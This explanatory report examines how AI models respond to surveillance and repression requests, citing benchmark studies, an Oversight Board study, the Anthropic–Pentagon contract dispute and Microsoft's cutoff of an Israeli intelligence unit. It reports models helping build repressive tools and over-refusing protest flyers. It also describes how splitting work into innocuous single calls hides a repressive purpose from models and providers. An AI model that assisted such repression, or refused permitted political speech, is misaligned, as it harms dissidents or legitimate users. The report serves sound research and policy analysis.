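These differences nearly disappeared at Level 6, where all five models did almost everything Hall asked. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added logging to software that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of a company. In another case, Claude told the user it had a significant concern and then did the work anyway. In one of the very few refusals, Claude declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

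Level 1 and Level 6 are relevant to different deployers. A small-town police chief with no technical staff might well type a plain request into a chatbot, and in March 2026 the best models would have refused it. A ministry with its own programmers has less reason to ask a model for a whole surveillance system. Its programmers would use a coding assistant for a few lines at a time, and most of their requests would look like Level 6. Each of those tasks is minor, and a competent programmer could do it without help, but a repressive database, like any other, consists largely of such tasks.

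OpenAI says it began releasing a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, and other companies have also replaced the models that Hall tested. The ranking may therefore have changed.

### What counts as a harmful request

Two other studies give quite different impressions of how often models help with surveillance, largely because they define a harmful request differently.

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 prompts about political harms, set in 34 countries and in periods from the 1830s to the present. The prompts cover seven subjects, including surveillance (98 prompts), censorship (87) and human rights violations (102). About a fifth of them ask for an opinion rather than for help. Pandey and colleagues left out any request that could plausibly be innocent, so the rest are blatant, such as one for a national poster campaign that equates dissent with treason.

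Pandey and colleagues tested eight models and used an automated classifier to judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. On the surveillance prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers 6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 10% and GPT-4o 16%. Five small open-weight models ranged from 22% to 36%. They also report a combined score for each model, but these scores should be treated with caution because Mistral 7B's is 27.7%, which is lower than its score on any of the seven subjects and so can't be an average of them.

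In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) found a much higher rate. They typed 55 plain requests into the free public version of ChatGPT, and it gave substantive guidance on surveillance in 33 cases (60%). They developed the requests by trial and error to see what kinds of help a chatbot would give, so the 60% does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. They ran each request once, and one person labelled the answers. They asked for only a single paragraph or a piece of code each time, which is much less than a government would need to build anything.

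ChatGPT treated most requests about cameras and sensors as routine engineering. It helped with six of the seven plain requests in that category, but with only four of the eleven about disinformation and censorship. Sometimes it refused and helped in the same answer, which someone counting only refusals would record as safe. When asked about an AI tool for suppressing protests, it said it could not give instructions for profiling dissidents, then described how such a system would combine data from different sources to find the organisers.

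Hussain and Vincent asked ChatGPT for a system that can recognise faces from 500 cameras at once, and counted the design it gave them as surveillance guidance. An airport might want the same system to look for people on a court's wanted list. Pandey and colleagues would presumably have excluded the request because of such uses. Hall would have included it only if it showed some sign of an authoritarian purpose.

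Hussain and Vincent accept that much surveillance has legitimate uses. Their requests also cover uses by private companies, such as monitoring fleet drivers, so not all of the 33 answers help with state repression. But some of the requests are hard to explain innocently, including one for a system to monitor journalists and activists and recommend action against each of them.

The choice of requests probably explains more of the gap between the two studies than the scoring does. Hussain and Vincent also scored the answers to their plain requests with Pandey and colleagues' classifier, which labelled 57% of them harmful. That is close to the 60% from Hussain and Vincent's own scoring and far above the 16% that Pandey and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. The two studies tested different OpenAI models, which may account for part of the difference.

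A test made up only of blatant requests measures how a model treats users who state their harmful intent. Hussain and Vincent's requests are closer to how officials write, but a model that refused all of them would be useless to the airport. Hall's Level 6 partly avoids both problems. The task is ordinary, but the code the model has to read contains evidence of the task's purpose, so it is fair to expect the model to notice.

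### What a test of one conversation misses

The police could use a model to write fines for 9,500 marchers. A clerk typing the letters would soon realise that everyone on the list had been at the same march, and might tell a journalist. But if software called the model separately for each letter and gave it only one name, address and amount, the model would have no reason to refuse. A tester who examined any single letter would see only an accurate, polite letter.

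Governments can divide most administrative work in this way, and usually do so for efficiency. Reading number plates, removing duplicate records, translating messages and scheduling hearings are all innocuous tasks. OpenAI notes that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A provider has a better chance of recognising the pattern across thousands of requests from the same account, unless the customer has arranged for the provider not to see them.

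The tests also leave out most of the deployer's system. Hall gave the models no background instructions, and Hussain and Vincent used ChatGPT without logging in. A ministry would connect the model to police databases and write its own instructions, perhaps telling the model that it works for a lawful public order unit. These additions might make the model more compliant or more suspicious. Outsiders cannot find out which without access to the ministry's version.

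Some governments don't use the public models. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it listed as one advantage that these models refuse less when working with classified information. That is reasonable, since an intelligence analyst cannot use a model that refuses to read secret documents. But it makes a test of the public Claude weak evidence about the version a government uses. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but not some models it trains for specialised purposes. A government can also download an open-weight model and retrain it to refuse less.

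Hall acknowledges a similar blind spot for AI companies. The head of a company who can alter a model at will could gain enormous power from it, and outsiders talking to the public version would see no sign of this. The instruction that Claude should refuse even Anthropic has the same weakness, because Anthropic can train a different Claude.

### Refusals that protect governments

The marchers may also want a model's help with flyers, translations and legal information, and a model that is cautious about political requests may refuse both them and the police.

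*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports tests of ten models from six companies, run in March 2026 by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions. Among other things, the Board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments in ten places. The authorities actively punish such criticism in five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) but not in the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones.

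| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

The Oversight Board sent its requests in English from Australia, mostly to computers in the US, so no Thai or Saudi law required the models to refuse. Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it declined to write a flyer about the king. Claude Opus 4 wrote that a flyer against the Chinese government could put people at risk. The danger is real, but the people taking the risk are usually better placed than a model to judge it. Most models refused flyers more often than poems, although flyers are more useful for organising.

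The Board could not tell why the models behaved this way. The cause might be the training data, a general caution about unrest or a deliberate restriction, and a model's own explanation is not reliable evidence. The Board found no significant difference between the two groups of countries in how often models refused to give an opinion of a government. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that several AI companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked them about the study.

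Deliberate restriction is more plausible for Chinese models, because Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with political requests that were identical except for the country. Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

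Researchers had already found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, where censors are often more concerned about people gathering than complaining. Liu and colleagues cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design. They point out that a restriction in a model's parameters is copied along with the model, unlike a restriction in the provider's own service. A student in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model may therefore get refusals that suit the Chinese authorities.

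Refusals can therefore protect people even when the deployer intends harm, but only if whoever decides what the model refuses means well. If that is a repressive state, or a developer that obeys one, refusals work against the people they could have protected.

DeepSeek's results are especially discouraging. In Hall's test, DeepSeek V3.2 resisted only a little over 20% of the plain authoritarian requests. In the Oversight Board's test, the older DeepSeek-V3 refused 35% of the requests for flyers and poems about restrictive governments. The versions and requests differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that DeepSeek is more willing to help with repression than with protest. Claude's results suggest a milder problem. The older Claude Sonnet 4 refused most of the requests for flyers and poems, so some of Claude's good performance in Hall's test might come from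 a general wariness of politics.

A model that refused everything political would get a perfect score from Hall at Level 1 but be useless to people organizing a march. Testers could detect this by pairing each request to identify the people at a march with a request to write a flyer for it, and reporting both refusal rates. A good model would refuse nearly all of the identification requests and almost none of the flyer requests.

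### Official evaluators

Governments run the evaluators with the best access to unreleased models, and they also decide which threats those evaluators study. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales.

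In the threat model behind this remit, the attackers are criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and the government is the defender. This focus makes sense because the institute has limited staff, a biological attack could kill a great many people, and the security services know things about such threats that academics do not. The institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks also protects people who dislike the government.

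But the Home Office has paid for some of the live facial recognition vans that British police use to scan crowds, so it would be an awkward partner for a study of whether a model would help those police track demonstrators. The new name doesn't rule out such a study, but a director who proposed one would have to explain how it fitted the remit.

The American counterpart has shown that an official evaluator can examine political control when a foreign state is responsible. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than American models did. The finding was useful, but the centre works for a government that also buys AI for its police and intelligence agencies, and it did not examine whether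 American models would help those agencies suppress dissent.

An official evaluator could use Liu and colleagues' method of sending the same repressive request many times, changing only the name of the government. If a model refused to help the Chinese government monitor protesters but agreed to help the British government, the result would be worth publishing. A government would probably be reluctant to pay for that test, so a parliament or a human rights commission would be a better sponsor. Academics can already run the test on public models, but they would need legal powers or the supplier's consent to test the versions that governments use.

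### Should a model judge its deployer's purpose?

Hall sets out both sides of this argument. One side holds that models are doing more of the work of institutions, and that without good values they will become tools for whoever controls them. The other holds that AI is a normal technology, and that people already have elections, laws and courts to decide how to use it. On this view, if models refuse what an elected government asks, private companies are in effect overruling the voters.

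OpenAI makes a related objection, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A writer in Lawfare similarly asks where Anthropic gets the power to give its product a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* adds that society usually reserves conscientious objection for people with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors.

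The marchers benefit from a refusal whether or not Claude has a conscience. The objection about authority is more serious. But a company that trains its model to obey every lawful order has also made a moral choice, and in a country where the government writes the laws to suit itself, that choice favours the government.

There is also the practical objection that models often lack the context to judge such requests. Hall notes that a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an ordinary public office or from a censor. Suppose a model handles 10,000 coding requests from public bodies, ten of which serve repression. If it recognises nine of the ten and wrongly refuses only 1% of the rest, it will turn away about 100 legitimate requests, and about eleven out of every twelve refusals will be mistakes. The public bodies, including any repressive ones, would soon switch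 to a model that refuses less often.

This objection is strong when the model has to guess a request's purpose, but much weaker when the purpose is obvious. In Hall's Level 6 tests the code made the purpose plain, and refusing to improve a tool for disrupting dissidents does not require subtle moral judgement. A model could also raise a concern before doing the work, as Claude did once. A warning takes a legitimate user a few seconds to read, and an uneasy programmer at the ministry might show it to a colleague. It would not stop a programmer who already knew what the software was for.

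The democratic objection is weaker when the request comes from a ministry that punishes people for opposing it, because that ministry can't easily appeal to the will of the voters. But a model would often struggle to tell whether it was dealing with that kind of government. Hungary's elected parliament authorised fines for people at Pride, and the voters removed the governing party a year later. A model that refused to help collect those fines in 2025 would have overruled an elected legislature to protect a peaceful assembly. Many people would approve of that refusal, but some of them would object if the same model refused to enforce a law they liked.

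Hall proposes that developers first make models better at identifying what they are helping to build. Democratic institutions, regulators and contracts would then determine what the models should do about it. This approach seems right where those institutions are independent of the deployer. Under a repressive government, the legislature and regulators usually side with the deployer, so only the contract with the supplier remains as a check.

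## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's limits on a state customer

Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and attack people without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security.

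Nobody has shown that the Pentagon intended either use, and it denies wanting them. The dispute still tests whether a supplier can hold a government to limits that the government rejects. Anthropic was better placed to do this than most suppliers would be, because it could take the government to court.

### Two limits in a permissive contract

Most of the public facts come from one of the lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

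Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gives ordinary customers. By January 2026 its terms permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. The limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so monitoring another country's whole population would not have broken it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits.

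### What each side said it wanted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He gave several technical reasons, including that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A well-meaning general could share these concerns, because they are about accidents.

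Amodei also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This argument doesn't depend on Claude making mistakes. A more reliable model would weaken the first argument but strengthen this one, just as a more accurate camera system would misidentify fewer bystanders but identify more marchers.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) stressed that Anthropic wanted to help defend the United States and other democracies. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give up the two limits. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

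The Pentagon said it had no plans to do what Anthropic feared. According to Common Dreams, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it.

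Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about who would decide what the contract's words covered. If mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, a contract for all lawful uses already excludes it, and either side could have accepted the other's wording without giving up much. But under Anthropic's term, the company could allege a breach over something that government lawyers had approved. Under the Pentagon's term, those lawyers would decide first, and for a secret programme their decision would quite possibly be final.

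### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

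On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

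The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, according to Anthropic's court brief (2026). Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

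When Michael later explained what he meant by an approval role, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions. Even so, the Pentagon's complaint about that proposal was reasonable, because an officer in an emergency would not want to telephone a software company.

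OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under Hegseth's January policy, the contract should include the "any lawful use" term. The deal reportedly also provided for a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", but he had just lost the customer to a competitor, so the memo is weak evidence about what the safety layer can do. Whether OpenAI's published red line against mass surveillance restrains the Pentagon depends on how the contract combines it with the "any lawful use" term.

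### What Anthropic could see and stop

Michael's memo described a supplier with its hand on the switch. The evidence before Lin described one with almost no control after delivery.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse some requests | Same method, but with fewer refusals for classified work |
| Monitoring | Detects some harmful use and can intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and cannot intervene |
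| Usage policy | Anthropic's full rules | Fewer rules, including the two limits |
| Shutting off a user | Anthropic can close the account | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model |

Anthropic can't read the prompts once it has handed the model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The two limits were therefore only promises. If an analyst had broken one, Anthropic would have found out from a leak, a newspaper or the Pentagon itself. It could then have gone to court or withheld its next model while the old one kept running.

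The Pentagon probably objected so strongly to a promise that nobody could check because large, law-abiding organisations take their contracts seriously. Lawyers would have to ask whether each new project complied, and contractors would turn down doubtful work. Such a term restrains a customer that intends to keep its word, but an agency planning a secret surveillance programme could sign the contract and ignore it.

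Training is the one safeguard that stays with the model on a classified network that Anthropic does not monitor. It also worried the judges who later ruled for the Pentagon. In *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the judges noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the example Lin discusses, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail soldiers, although a general has good reason to want to know in advance what a model will refuse.

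### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still using Claude. The US military selected targets with the help of Maven, a system built by the data company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

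One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press accounts citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei had responded that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

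According to current accounts, the deaths were an accident or a risk that commanders accepted, not something they wanted. Neither of Anthropic's limits clearly applied. The victims were not Americans under surveillance, and if a person approved the strike, the weapon was not fully autonomous. In practice, very little human review can satisfy that second limit. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, so each may have had much longer per target, but the limit as reported did not set a minimum time or say what the person approving a target had to check.

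Amodei's answer reveals more about how little a supplier can see of how customers use its model. The strike was one of the most widely reported events of the war, and months later the head of the company still couldn't say whether its model was involved. A supplier in that position has little chance of noticing a surveillance programme that the customer is trying to hide.

### Two rulings under two laws

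Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the first designation and both public orders later that month, and on 27 August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation two to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
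|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law first passed in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did Anthropic present the kind of risk the law covers? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |

Under the older law, a supply-chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress meant hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company doesn't become a potential adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on its terms. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust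 Anthropic.

Lin concluded that the distrust came from Anthropic's public criticism. Michael's memo had tied the growing risk to the company's statements in the press, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the limits had been in force for two years and no one at the Pentagon had raised such a concern. But for most of that time the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to remove the limits, which weakens Lin's answer.

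Lin's other reasons are harder to dispute. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures first and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress did not explain this. The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, whereas the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk. Besides the refusals, they pointed to a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. They held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)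 quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. They thought the president and the secretary, rather than judges, should weigh that risk against others.

A difference in wording may explain part of the disagreement. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so the government does not have to call the supplier an adversary. Even so, the majority's concern about unexpected shutdowns could apply to almost any supplier, because every leading American AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The trade group CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their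 position.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her remarks suggest that she thought the law was about companies that hide flaws in their products, rather than companies that argue with their customers in public.

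Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different designations and because appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit. The Ninth Circuit had put an earlier government appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's boycott, and other agencies do not have to obey Trump's ban. The courts disagree about whether the same officials, in the same week, were punishing speech. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Lin, the Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

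On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

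### What "lawful" leaves open

In a country with independent courts, a promise to use AI only lawfully gives substantial protection against anything that a statute or the constitution clearly forbids. It gives less protection against conduct that the law has not yet been updated to cover, or whose legality only the government's own lawyers have examined.

Amodei gave the example of detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, which American agencies can buy on the open market without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and an agency would once have needed a great many analysts to combine millions of them. With a capable model, it could assemble a profile of each person in the country. Parnell could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal while an agency lawfully built such profiles, if the agency's lawyers did not count that as surveillance.

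The government's reading of the law can also be wrong for years. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a section of the Patriot Act that covered items "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers persuaded a secret court that everyone's records were relevant. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme. A supplier with an "all lawful uses" contract would have had no grounds to object during those years, even if it had known about the programme.

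Sometimes the customer both writes and interprets the rule. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has long been a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can revise it. A legislature can go further and change what is lawful. In 2025 Hungarian police could fine people for attending Pride, and a supplier that had promised them "all lawful uses" would have been helping them do it. That phrase places no limit on a government that changes the law whenever the law gets in its way.

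The American government is not in that position, and one piece of evidence is that a court eventually ruled against it in the phone records case. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) introduced a brief supporting Anthropic, in which the two civil liberties groups argued that existing law is inadequate against AI surveillance of data the government already holds. Their claim about the law can be true whatever the Pentagon intends.

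### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Trump and Hegseth argued that command of the military belongs to the president elected by the American people, not to the unelected head of Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, makes the argument more carefully. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that the military depends on reserving control over lawful military uses.

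Amodei's side can reply that declining to sell is not a veto, because the Pentagon could still buy from the other vendors Hegseth had mentioned. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but she found that the further attempt to punish Anthropic was illegal.

Thayer's point still has some merit, because a customer can't replace an important system overnight. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove them. During that time, a supplier that could switch its model off would have held something close to a veto. Lin found that Anthropic had no such switch, which answers this concern but also means that the company's limits had very little force.

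In a February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei argued that the technology was outpacing the law and that Congress needed to set formal limits. Anthropic did not need such a law to decline a sale, though one could object that a company should not enforce the law it wants before Congress acts. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it. That could mean that Congress is too slow or that it has not agreed, but Anthropic could decline the sale in either case.

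Neither side has resolved the tension between justifying a supplier's limit and making it effective. A limit that only one supplier insists on is easy to justify because the customer can go elsewhere, but for the same reason it prevents very little. It would be effective if every leading supplier insisted on it, but then a few companies would be deciding what an elected government could do.

The Pentagon's response has made a shared limit less likely. Losing only its agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. Lin's ruling removed the widest of those measures, but only after months of litigation that a smaller company might not have survived. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports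 Anthropic's warning that other American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Some people at those companies appear to agree. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, supported Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Thayer filed the only brief supporting the government.

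The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, while its lawyers were defending the designations, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. A supplier with a model that good has some bargaining power even after a public quarrel, while one whose product could be replaced in a week would have much less and would probably accept the Pentagon's terms.

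## Microsoft and OpenAI: cutting off customers found to use AI for surveillance

Nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke either of Anthropic's limits, but Microsoft and OpenAI have both had to decide what to do about customers who broke theirs. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. OpenAI has banned several groups of apparently Chinese ChatGPT accounts whose users were working on tools to watch protesters and dissidents. There is no good evidence that the surveillance stopped in either case.

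### A million calls an hour

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American NSA. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets published a joint investigation of its dealings with Microsoft, based on leaked company documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit used to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Microsoft engineers then helped it set up a separate, customised area of Azure, the company's cloud platform, where it could store the calls of millions of Palestinians, whether or not they were suspects. Several sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

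The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of that data may not have come from Unit 8200. A later *Guardian* report, republished by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. At the same sound quality, the archive would hold about 140 million hours, or roughly a day of audio for every person in Gaza and the West Bank.

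Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for one. Other sources said the project had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives, and the military says it fights terrorism in accordance with international law. These accounts are compatible, since an archive of everybody's calls will contain some real plots. But the project was meant to record everybody, so the unit accepted the loss of privacy as a means to its purpose, and greater accuracy would not have removed that harm.

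### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft (2025) had already reported in May 2025, after protests by its employees, on an internal review of the matter and additional fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The company added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

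After the August investigation, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the company had cut off only "a small subset of services to only one unit" and left most of its contract with the military intact.

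Microsoft confirmed that the ministry used its storage and AI services but, despite what the headlines suggested, did not confirm what the unit stored. Microsoft's staff and Covington's worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, leaves those findings unchanged and adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the terms.

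Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May. By August it also had a specific allegation to check, about a named unit, a country and a type of data. The conclusions it published in May were mostly about whether its technology had harmed people, and a bill for storage in the Netherlands wouldn't suggest harm to someone who didn't know what data was stored there.

Some employees may also have known more than they told headquarters. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of space for audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft says it was unaware that anyone was using its services to monitor civilians. In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the subsidiary's head was leaving after an investigation into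 whether the local office had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers in its governance department had left too. Microsoft declined to respond to the report.

### The accounts OpenAI banned

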